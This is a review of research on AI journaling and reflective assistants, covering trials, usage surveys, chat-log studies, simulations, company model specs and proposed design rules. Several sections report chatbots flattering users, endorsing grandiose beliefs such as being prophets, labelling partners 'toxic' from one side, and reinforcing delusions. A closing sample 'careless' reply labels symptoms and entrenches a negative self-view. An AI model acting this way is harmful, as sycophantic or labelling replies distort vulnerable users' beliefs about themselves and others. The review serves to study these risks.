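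The study had no control group, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. Students' moods can change for many reasons over eight weeks of a college term. The app's design also included a minute of deep breathing before each entry, which might help by itself. The team planned to exclude people with high depression scores because nobody would be screening the prompts for sensitive content. That precaution was sensible, but the study therefore provides little evidence about the users most likely to ruminate.

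The students could compare two kinds of prompt because the app switched from personalised to generic ones for the last two weeks. Most (85%) said the personalised prompts led to deeper reflection at least sometimes. They wrote more about their own experiences and relationships in response to personalised prompts, and used more emotional language in response to generic ones. But everyone received the generic prompts last, when the novelty had presumably worn off.

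*Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026) also used phone data to check whether writing led to action. It compared the relevant behaviour in the three days before and the three days after each of 369 existing MindScape entries. Behaviour improved in 45.8% of cases. Random fluctuation alone should produce improvement about half the time, or somewhat less for things people rarely do, such as going to the gym, so there is no sign here that the entries changed behaviour overall.

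Walking increased after 58% of the relevant entries and incoming text messages after 63%, while phone calls and conversations over meals, which depend on other people, increased after fewer than a third. People stated an intention about half the time when a prompt invited them to set a goal, and about a tenth of the time when it was open-ended. Across all entries, however, stating an intention did not predict improvement. The clearest exception was incoming texts, which rose after all eight entries that stated an intention. Mehjabin and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research, and eight entries are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

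### When the AI helps write the entry

Several other studies were mainly about how people would use a new tool. None had a group that wrote without AI, but they show where the software's words can enter a person's account.

Taewan Kim and colleagues (2024) tested MindfulDiary with psychiatric patients, which is unusual for an AI journal. Twenty-eight people with major depression used it for four weeks. GPT-4 asked them about their day, within limits that mental health professionals helped set, and their psychiatrists could review the entries. Patients produced fuller daily records, and the psychiatrists felt they understood their patients' lives better. The study was not designed to test whether the patients' depression improved or whether they came to see themselves differently. Because a clinician was reading the entries, it is also weak evidence about people who use such a tool alone.

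Song and colleagues tested ExploreSelf with 19 people in 2025. Users describe a personal problem, the model suggests themes and questions, and users choose which to pursue. Participants liked this mix of guidance and freedom and felt it deepened their reflection. But people can also feel they are gaining insight when they ruminate, so that feeling isn't enough to show whether the tool helped.

DiaryMate suggests whole sentences for people to use in their journal entries. In a ten-day study by Taewan Kim and colleagues (2024), 24 people used these suggestions to consider their experiences from several perspectives. But they also relied on the model too much, often favouring its emotional expressions over their own.

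The DiaryMate study is the most direct evidence from a journaling tool that an AI can change how people describe their feelings. The AI's influence may also be harder to spot afterwards than in an AI rewrite of a finished account, which many of Yang's participants recognised as someone else's work. DiaryMate users chose each sentence while writing, and a month later may remember it as their own. If another feature then analysed the emotions in the entry, it would partly be analysing the model's wording. The study was too short to show whether the borrowed descriptions lasted.

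InnerPond instead represents a person's story as several voices. The user and the AI create characters, such as a creative self or a fearful self, who talk to one another on lotus leaves in a virtual pond. The designers first used stones but dropped them because they suggested fixed and separate identities. They also wanted the voices to coexist without one having to win, whereas the career agent kept pressing for a choice.

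In *InnerPond*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried a tool that presents parts of the self as separate voices with 17 young adults who were each deciding between two careers. Participants came to see the voices as connected parts of a larger self, and some began to think less about outside pressure and more about what suited them. The researchers built the tool to explore design ideas and did not set out to test its effectiveness, so these results are only tentative evidence that it can help people avoid a fixed narrative about themselves. A named "fearful self" could also become a label if it reappeared every week.

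### Turning regrets into plans

In *Breaking Negative Cycles*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested a system for turning reflection into action. It is sometimes grouped with AI journals, although its users received no AI-generated replies. The study recruited 20 people with a recurring regret or unmet wish that they had some power to change. For 15 days, participants recorded voice entries, which the app transcribed. Every five days, they reviewed the transcripts, thought of other ways the events could have gone, and wrote "if–then" plans for the next time.

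Half the participants answered a few open-ended prompts. The other half answered more structured ones, based on the psychologist James Gross's theory about the points at which people can regulate an emotion, from choosing a situation to changing their response. Both groups became better at noticing when a way of coping was not working and trying another, with no reliable difference between them. The structured group wrote nearly twice as many plans (6.5 against 3.3 per session) and reported carrying out about one more in each five-day period. The number carried out is better evidence that the structure helped, because more prompts would naturally produce more plans.

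The open-ended group had to answer "What could you have done differently?", which is close to the question that may have spoiled happy memories in Lyubomirsky's third experiment. In this trial the question was about regrets and led to a plan, so it may have done less harm. But one person in the group said, "I often repeated myself ... I wasn't moving forward." A participant in the structured group said the prompts had made them realise they were fixating on one moment.

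Those comments describe rumination, which the researchers designed the system to interrupt, but they did not include a rumination questionnaire. They also had no group that kept a voice diary without making plans. People selected for a regret that was bothering them several times a week might well have improved over two weeks anyway. Kim and colleagues plan a larger study in which AI will help people come up with plans. Some participants had wanted this help because they ran out of ideas.

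### Daily conversations with a chatbot

In the largest relevant trial, Fang and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to have ordinary conversations with ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The task for people assigned personal topics resembled keeping a daily AI journal.

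Compared with people who could talk about anything, those assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used it more, whatever their assignment, were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, dependence and problematic use, none of which measures what people believe about themselves. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether four weeks of personal conversation with one affects people differently from four weeks of keeping a diary.

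*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of the wellbeing app Flourish. Users gained slightly more in positive mood, calm and well-being than a control group, with standardised coefficients of about 0.04. The app had no reliable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. People used it for only about five to 20 minutes a week, so more intensive use might have a larger effect, good or bad.

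### How much the designs can show

| Tool | What people got back | Participants and length | Comparison | Evidence on self-understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career agent, larger study | Restatements, praise and questions | 224 completed; ten days, then a one-month follow-up | Same questions on a form | Commitment to career plans, and doubts |
| Resonance | A suggested activity quoting good memories | 55; two weeks | Same journal without AI | None |
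| *Letters from Future Self* | A letter or chat from an AI "future self" | 36; one week | Writing the reply oneself | Career self-concept |
| MindScape | Prompts based on phone data | 20; eight weeks | None | Self-reflection score |
| MindfulDiary | Questions about the day | 28 patients; four weeks | None | Participants' accounts |
| ExploreSelf | Themes and questions | 19; short study | None | Participants' accounts |
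| DiaryMate | Suggested sentences | 24; ten days | None | Participants' accounts |
| InnerPond | A conversation among "inner voices" | 17; short study | None | Participants' accounts |
| Reflection-to-action system | Fixed prompts, no AI replies | 20; 15 days | Two sets of prompts | Emotional clarity score |
| ETH Zurich pilot | AI diary | 50 planned; two or four weeks | Shorter against longer use | None |
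| MIT and OpenAI trial | ChatGPT conversations | 981; four weeks | Other topics, text or voice | None |

Only three of these 11 studies had a control group that wrote without AI. Two of those three, on the career agent and the letters, used questionnaires about how people see themselves, and both concerned careers. None of the 11 had people use a tool for more than two months, although MindScape came close. No study tested whether people's beliefs about themselves became more accurate, and none reports a result for rumination, though several of the research teams mention it as a danger.

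Harm to individuals is just as hard to assess. Some participants described bad experiences, such as having to imagine a suggestion that touched on a difficult part of their lives. But none of the three controlled studies reports how many people got clearly worse with and without AI, so a small average benefit could hide harm to a few users, as with mood tracking.

In *Digital Reflections*, Ash (2024) registered an ETH Zurich pilot that would give 50 students an AI diary for two or four weeks and measure their depression and anxiety. It recruited students who were using the university's counselling service, so it would have added people at higher risk. The trial was due to end in June 2024, but its registry entry still describes it as ongoing and lists no results. It had no group without AI, so it could at most have shown whether four weeks had a different effect from two.

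*Monitoring students' well-being through journal analysis* is the protocol for a two-week study that randomly assigns 100 German students to speak or type their journal entries. The students also say which kinds of AI feedback they like, but these results would not fill the gap either.

### Does pointing to action explain the better results?

The more encouraging results come from tools that direct people towards things they can do or memories they enjoy. Resonance suggests an outing, many MindScape prompts ask about everyday behaviour, and the reflection-to-action system ends with a plan. These results fit those of Watkins's concreteness training and Kramer's feedback on good moments.

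But two of those three studies had no group that wrote without AI, and people in studies often improve whatever they do, as De Vuyst's control group did. Only Resonance included such a group, and the difference between its groups was small and uncertain.

The career trial is also a poor example of reflection without action, because its participants chose a strategy and planned three concrete steps with deadlines. The AI group still ended up slightly less settled about their careers than those who did the same exercise on a form. Part of the apparent contrast between the trials may come from their measures, because one measured depression and the other career identity. Someone could become less depressed and less sure of their career at the same time.

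ZELF-i, the Dutch trial of emailed mood reports, came closer to isolating the difference between reports on activities and reports on worry and brooding, though it didn't use an LLM. Depression fell by about the same amount in both groups. The few patients who stopped because of the questions were all in the worry and brooding group, but this is only a weak reason to prefer reports on activities.

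So the evidence for action-focused tools comes more from the older psychology research than from trials of AI journals. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Resonance, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, roughly nine times as many as Resonance had.

Action-focused tools may improve mood without improving self-understanding. In the career conversations, people expressed an insight about themselves in 14.6% of their turns during the first activity, when they talked about their interests and their past, compared with 2.8% while they were making plans.

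## What surveys, chat logs, simulations and case reports show

Far more people talk to AI about themselves than any trial has recruited, and some do so for much longer than the trials lasted. Surveys, stored conversations and medical notes cover people the trials missed, including some in serious trouble. But people choose when to use a chatbot, often because something is already wrong, so its effects are hard to separate from their reasons for using it.

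### How many people do this

In 2025, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The service had 700 million weekly users at the time. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* cites that figure against the idea that AI is becoming people's therapist. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is still about 48 million a day.

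Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and found a higher share.

Surveys count people instead of messages, and most give much higher figures. HT World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* (2026) reports that in surveys by RAND, an American research institute, use rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% by November. *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2025) had reported the earlier figure. The British figure for teenagers in the table comes from the Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*.

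| Counted | Share | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages, 2025 | 1.9% | Relationships and personal reflection |
| About 639,000 Claude conversations, March and April 2026 | 6% | Guidance on what to do in one's own life |
| Over 24,000 students in England | 2.7% | Using chatbots for mental health support |
| US adolescents and young adults, November 2025 | 19% | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
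| Nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales | 25% | Using AI for mental health support in the past year |
| 1,500 US young adults | 34% | Ever using chatbots for mental health support |

Much of the variation in the estimates comes from researchers counting different things. If everyone sent ChatGPT 50 messages a week, including one about a quarrel, only 2% of messages would be about personal matters, but 100% of people surveyed would report having raised them. Asking whether people have "ever" done so also counts those who tried it once, and "advice when stressed" could include help with an exam timetable.

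The gap between 2.7% and 25% is harder to explain, because both surveys counted young people and covered England. Differences in age, wording, recruitment and the period asked about could contribute. None of these figures measures how many people receive a description of themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for a breathing exercise may get no such description, while someone who asks for help with a work email may be told that they sound defensive.

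### Low mood and chatbot use

Surveys also link chatbot use to depressive symptoms, but they cannot show which came first. Suppose 20% of young adults are depressed, and that half of the depressed group and 30% of the rest have used a chatbot for support. Overall, 34% would have used one, as in the American survey. Among users, 29% would be depressed, compared with 15% of non-users, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mood.

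A survey like this could fail to detect either a benefit or some harm from chatbots. If chatbots had cured a fifth of the depressed users, for example, depression would still be more common among users (24%) than among non-users. Isolation might also cause both the depression and the chatbot use.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to get closer to cause and effect by following the same people over time. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", meaning the companion chatbot Replika. They then collected each person's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. After matching similar users, the researchers estimated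 Replika's effect as:

effect = change among Replika users − change among comparison users

Replika users came to write more about grief and focus more on other people, but their posts also contained more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The subtraction removes constant differences between the groups, but not the effect of a bereavement or break-up just before someone downloads a companion app. In one post that the researchers paraphrase, a person who was losing friends wondered whether Replika could help with the loneliness. The first post may also come long after the first use, and a forum where others discuss loneliness gives people a new place to write about their own. In 18 interviews, users described emotional support and practice for social situations, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

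Yuna, an AI mental health coach that employers offer to staff, is closer to a reflective assistant because it ends each session with a summary. In *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna*, McAlister, Jewell and colleagues analysed the records of 5,549 users. People rated their mood and stress on a slider before each session and could do so again afterwards. Both improved within sessions, with medium effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.56.

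There is much less evidence for the word "sustained" in the title. From one session to the next, people's starting mood improved by an average of 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that rate, it would take about 500 sessions to match the improvement of about 0.10 that women showed within a single session.

Selection affects both results. About 62% of users had only one session, and 75.3% of sessions had no rating afterwards, so people who left annoyed may be missing from the averages. There was also no control group. People tend to open such an app when they feel unusually bad, and some would have felt better 20 minutes later anyway. But the same habit could hide a lasting benefit. Someone whose life was improving might open Yuna less often but feel just as bad each time, so their mood at the start of sessions would hardly change. A journal written mainly on bad days could hide improvement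 in the same way.

### What people ask about themselves

Stored conversations avoid some of the problems of surveys because researchers can see what people actually asked. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026 in *LLMs as Oracles*, a separate project from Cheng's sycophancy experiments. Software sorted personal questions by whether the user was asking the model for a verdict or for help in reaching one. For example, a user who writes "Why do I keep procrastinating?" is asking the model to interpret them, while one who writes "List common reasons for procrastination" is left to do the interpreting.

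Participants increasingly asked the model to interpret them, another person or a situation. Among an individual's personal questions, the odds of such a request rose by 76% a year. In two public collections of chat logs, users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of questions about understanding people or judging conduct.

The researchers counted only explicit requests, so these figures probably miss much of what happens in an AI journal. They excluded conversations used as a diary and messages in which people simply described their feelings. The donors were also unusual. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified as regular users for personal matters, and only 52 completed the study.

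Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent kind of request. When a type of verdict-seeking was among a person's three most common uses, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other types of request. Surveys that ask people how they use chatbots may therefore miss much of their verdict-seeking.

The donors then saw charts of their own use, with example messages. This was a small trial of automated feedback, and it affected how some of them described themselves. In written comments, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis, 35 expressed surprise and 19 said they planned to seek fewer verdicts. One asked whether they were giving their autonomy to ChatGPT, and another explained the pattern by writing, "I doubt myself a LOT".

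As Forer's experiment showed, this wide acceptance does not mean the charts were right. Human annotators agreed with the software's labels on only 72% to 74% of a test sample, though the donors could check the examples against their memory. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up with the donors, so nobody knows whether the new self-descriptions lasted.

People also give general assistants plenty of material for such descriptions without intending to keep a journal. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of donated logs, found personal data in 51% of conversations about health. Personal data appeared in more than 35% of turns when people treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant.

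### When users accept the model's account

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what users come to believe. Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their values. They distinguished conversations that could have this effect from those in which the user showed signs that it had happened, such as acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

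A severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations, and signs of actions that went against the user's values appeared in 0.018%. The study found no such signs for value judgments.

The 0.048% includes conspiracy theories and other beliefs unrelated to the self, so the rate for beliefs about oneself is presumably lower. A substantial share of the potential distortions concerned users' self-concept, identity or ability, though claims about what other people were thinking were more common. In the most extreme conversations about identity, Claude agreed with users that they were prophets or chosen ones, and the users built a more elaborate account of themselves each time it agreed.

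About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me". Claude called partners "narcissistic" or "toxic" after hearing one side, and some users ended relationships based on its judgments. Others sent messages Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Some of Yang's participants reacted similarly to AI rewrites of their own stories, though they had not sent those to anyone.

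Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably minimums, because people may never return to tell Claude that they regret something. But errors in the ratings could also make the rates too high. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.02%. In the validation test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

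A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to the share of people affected, because a few vulnerable people may account for most cases and the study could not link conversations by the same user. Someone who has ten conversations a week would face a risk of about 22% over a year if every conversation carried the same independent risk of 0.048%, which is almost certainly not the case.

User ratings would not reveal the problem. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average, as well as those in which they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their values, presumably because they had noticed doing so.

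In Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance, Claude agreed excessively in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. When users pushed back, the overall rate was 18%. One person asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched back and forth between answers after the person objected. The later Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

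The second answer is more useful because it separates the texts from the worry about them. It would become less accurate if a memory feature saved "anxious in relationships" because of one worried evening. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

### Conversations that went badly wrong

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The chatbots summarised what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages, and gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5%. The researchers often saw the two together, with the chatbot rephrasing a remark, extending it, and then telling the person how exceptional they were.

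Reflective assistants also mainly summarise what people tell them, and these logs do not show that summarising is dangerous. Nepal's career agent restated or interpreted people's words in most of its turns, and its users ended up only slightly less sure of their plans. What the chatbots added seems more likely to cause problems than the restatement, but Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary users. They also excluded logs without apparent delusions, so their sample cannot show how often conversations involving delusions occur.

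### Simulated users

Testing whether a chatbot can make a paranoid person worse would be unethical, so some researchers have used a second chatbot in place of the person.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies can reinforce each other. They illustrated this with 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a person troubled by an incident at work, with a preset level of paranoia. The other played the chatbot and was instructed to respond in one of six styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia in the simulated user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa.

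The instructions account for part of this result, because the researchers told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, to imitate habits a chatbot might pick up over a long conversation. The same model also generated both sides of the conversation, so any tendency it has to match the tone of earlier messages would have affected both.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on real people. From a 2019 Reddit archive, the researchers selected 1,166 users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal. They matched these users with people who did not post about mental health. GPT-5-nano read five posts by each person and imitated that person in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. A classifier scored the language of each turn from 0 to 1. Scores rose steadily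 for simulated users based on the mental health posters and stayed level or fell for those based on the comparison group.

The classifier had learned to distinguish posts in the mental health forums from posts in forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. Some of the mental health forums were about feeling detached from oneself, which is not a delusion. A simulated user who wrote more about feeling unreal could therefore score higher without expressing a false belief.

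The researchers checked that each simulated user wrote like the original person. The average correlation between their patterns of word use was 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for a randomly chosen person. This check measured only style. The posts dated from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so they don't show how these people would respond to it.

A simulated user also has no beliefs or symptoms to change. The simulated conversations ran for a fixed number of turns, but a real person might get bored, take a day to think, ask a friend or close the app. Simulations therefore cannot show how many people would be persuaded, who they would be or how long the effect would last.

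Simulations are better suited to testing the software. When Shimgekar and colleagues had the models take the simulated user's current score into account, the rise became much smaller. Researchers could test AI journals in a similar way by inventing a diary in which the writer's mood stays the same for six months, then checking whether the weekly summaries become gloomier or keep repeating an old label. This test would require no assumptions about how a person would react.

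### Individual cases

Doctors have started to describe patients whose illness involved a chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a case study by Pierre and colleagues of one person's delusional experience. They also cite Olsen and colleagues, who reviewed psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. Two of Dohnány's co-authors have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis and mania at their clinics in the UK.

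In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR reported that a 29-year-old woman had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend (Chatterjee, 2026, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*). The makers of a reflective assistant therefore cannot assume that anyone else knows what a user has written, even if the user has a therapist. The case does not show whether she would have told someone if she had not used ChatGPT.

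Cases like these show that something can happen, but not how often or why. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and some of them will become seriously ill that week for reasons unrelated to it. Doctors and journalists are also more likely to hear about the worst outcomes than about people a chatbot helped or did not affect.

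## What a reflective assistant should avoid

Makers of reflective assistants have to decide how their tools reply before anyone knows the long-term effects. Academics have proposed principles for AI journals, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published general rules for their models. These principles and rules, together with evidence from trials and experiments, suggest seven behaviours an assistant should avoid.

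### The Reflective Agency Framework

*Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles for AI journals. The principles are meant to protect what the paper calls reflective agency, a person's capacity to interpret their own experience.

Kim and colleagues argue mainly from philosophy. Aristotle held that an action is voluntary when it originates in a person who knows the circumstances, and from this they conclude that an insight should originate with the user. But Aristotle thought that a sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm also acts voluntarily, because he still makes the choice. By that reasoning, a tool may help someone in distress as long as the person makes the final judgment.

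The researchers then compared six apps by reading their documentation and using them. They chose Day One, Mindsera, Rosebud, Replika and two mental health chatbots, Wysa and Youper.

| Principle | What it asks of the tool | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | Let the user start the reflection and decide what it means | Day One offered templates; Mindsera generated summaries of the user's mental state |
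| Calibrated responsiveness | Help more when the user needs it and step back when they don't | Replika adapted to the user's mood; Wysa kept to a fixed structure |
| Reflective ambiguity | Leave room for several readings | Mindsera and Rosebud showed an overview straight after the entry |
| Transparency of mediation | Let users see how the tool reached its output | Mindsera and Rosebud introduced their AI features but did not show how they reached an interpretation |
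| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | Support growth over time, in line with the user's values | Mindsera did most to connect old and new entries; Wysa kept each session separate |

A Mindsera mood display might show "25% stress and 75% frustration". People don't write diary entries in percentages, so users can't check these figures against what they wrote.

The comparison describes features but does not measure their effects. It also went out of date quickly. Kim and colleagues used Day One as their example of an app that leaves nearly everything to the user, but Day One now offers AI chats that draw on stored notes.

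They also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen preferred to start reflection always or mostly by themselves, and the other four wanted an equal balance. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. But nearly all wanted to hear the AI's perspective in some form. One, who used journaling to manage grief, thought that "having AI point out repeated issues" might bring insight.

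Fifteen respondents rated AI that expands their entries as very helpful, compared with 10 for AI that condenses them into summaries or tags. Kim and colleagues take this as support for leaving meaning open. But their examples of expansion included interpretations as well as prompts, so some respondents may have been praising the behaviour that the first principle warns against. The gap of five people could also be due to chance, since the p-value would be 0.06 even if nobody preferred condensing.

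The researchers acknowledge that users may prefer things that don't help them in the long run. For example, respondents wanted more guidance when they felt sad or anxious. But in the rumination experiments, abstract questions did harm specifically when people's mood was low, so the kind of guidance matters as much as the amount.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its GPT models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values. Two of them bear directly on self-understanding. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability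 to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The new version also has rules for using memories and past conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the rule that GPT "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". GPT should consider whether the information might be out of date or easy to misread. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and avoid treating a one-off request as a lasting preference. If the user asks how it used their history, it should give a full and accurate answer. In the diary example, the user said they snapped at their partner. "Irritability towards partner" was the software's inference, and under these rules GPT should not present it as something the user said.

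In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), OpenAI counts both placing the order without asking and flatly refusing as violations. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. An assistant could likewise treat a person's old statement about their own character as something they may have changed their mind about.

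OpenAI also seeks a middle ground between obedience and paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

On dependence, 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT should encourage users' involvement with the people around them, where that fits their goals, and should not replace those relationships. If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off, then let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together. This rule could apply to a journal. Someone who wants to know themselves better might learn more from sorting a month of entries with help than from reading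 a finished summary.

Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* that the document advises Claude on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. An assistant faces that trade-off when someone who has let a friend down writes "I'm a terrible friend". OpenAI's memory rules are easier to check, because anyone with the transcript can see whether a model presented an inference as the user's own statement. It is much harder to agree on whether a reply balanced honesty and compassion well.

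Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude. Constantin adds that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a company that builds a journaling app on GPT could make it more assertive than ChatGPT.

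### Seven behaviours to avoid

First, a reflective assistant should avoid interpreting an entry before the user has. It could ask what the user makes of an event, then offer its own reading if they want one. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has compared an assistant that interprets first with one that waits. But students in the Maastricht experiments made up explanations for symptom scores they had never given, and DiaryMate's users often favoured the model's emotional expressions over their own.

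An assistant should also not claim a pattern without saying how many entries support it. It could also give the dates of those entries and the number of days without an entry. The arithmetic in the 30-day example shows that an accurate summary of a journal can misdescribe a life, but no experiment has tested whether adding these numbers corrects the reader's impression. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 13 of 20 respondents said that transparency, such as clear references for the AI's insights, would increase their trust.

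Fairly direct evidence suggests that an assistant should not offer symptom labels unasked. After the Toronto workshop on ADHD, more healthy young adults thought they might have the disorder, though the information did not come from an AI assistant. An assistant can keep to the user's own words, such as "tired on four days". If the user asks about a condition, the assistant can explain it along with more ordinary causes of the same complaints.

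Repeated abstract "why" questions are risky when someone feels low. Randomised experiments support this, though none tested weeks of such questions from an assistant. An assistant could instead ask what happened and what the user might do next time, or ask nothing.

The rule against treating an old self-description as current has the least evidence behind it. It rests on the common-sense view that people change and the worry that a repeated label could become a fixed narrative. No study has followed what happens when software keeps repeating a label. An assistant could show the date of the old remark and make it easy to correct. When Kim and colleagues asked how AI should respond after misreading an entry, 11 respondents wanted an easy way to correct the mistake and none chose follow-up questions.

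Endorsing or inflating a user's judgment of themselves has the strongest evidence against it, at least when the judgment is flattering. The evidence comes from sycophancy experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who did not test agreement with harsh judgments. Whether the judgment is flattering or harsh, the assistant could return to what the user did and ask how the other person might have seen it.

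The evidence is mixed on whether to encourage people to track themselves more and more. Patients who kept pain diaries were less likely to feel recovered, but mood tracking did no clear harm on average. The case for caution is therefore stronger for physical symptoms than for moods. Users may welcome encouragement. Thirteen of Kim and colleagues' respondents thought reminders would help them keep up a journaling habit, and eight chose streaks or rewards. An assistant could let users decide how often to write, suggest an end date for any symptom log, and leave them alone when they stop.

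### Two replies to the same month

Suppose someone writes 11 entries in April, seven of them about bad days. They mention being tired on four days. They snapped at their partner on the 4th, the 12th and the 20th, and on the 20th they wrote "I'm a terrible partner". On the 4th, the couple cooked dinner afterwards and had a nice evening. On the 24th, a conversation about money stayed calm. The writer also mentions three phone calls with their mother. Two came before the arguments on the 4th and the 12th, and one was on the 27th, when there was no argument. The assistant has also stored a remark from last June, "I'm bad at conflict".

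At the end of the month, the writer asks for a summary. A careless assistant might reply:

> April was a hard month, and there's a clear pattern. You get irritable with the people closest to you, and your exhaustion makes it worse. Ongoing fatigue and irritability can be signs of depression. You've always been bad at conflict, so it makes sense that you feel like a terrible partner, and it takes courage to admit that. Why do you push away the people you love? Why is it so hard to let things go? Try rating your mood and energy three times a day so we can get to the bottom of this.

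A more careful one might reply:

> You wrote on 11 days in April, and seven of those entries describe a bad day. I don't know what the other 19 days were like. You mentioned being tired on four days. You snapped at your partner on the 4th, 12th and 20th, and on the 20th you called yourself a terrible partner. You also had a nice evening cooking together on the 4th, and a calm talk about money on the 24th. You'd spoken to your mother before two of the arguments, but a call on the 27th wasn't followed by one. That's too little to show a link. How would you sum up the month? We could go through one of those evenings step by step, or leave it there.

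The careless reply breaks all seven rules, yet most of its sentences sound reasonable and kind. It turns three arguments into a trait and four tired days into "ongoing fatigue", then presents both as possible signs of depression. The word "always" turns a remark from last June into a permanent fact. The reply praises the writer's courage in admitting that they are a terrible partner, which implies that they are one. Its "why" questions assume that the writer pushes people away, so the writer can't answer them directly without accepting that assumption.

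The careful reply leaves out last June's remark because the writer asked about April. It gives the date when the writer used the phrase "terrible partner" and mentions two other events they recorded around that time, without disputing the phrase.

The link with the phone calls is doubtful. If the three calls and three arguments had been spread at random among the 11 entries, at least two calls would have fallen in the same entry as an argument about 15% of the time. A model that compared 20 pairs of themes like these would find, on average, about three "patterns" this strong by chance.

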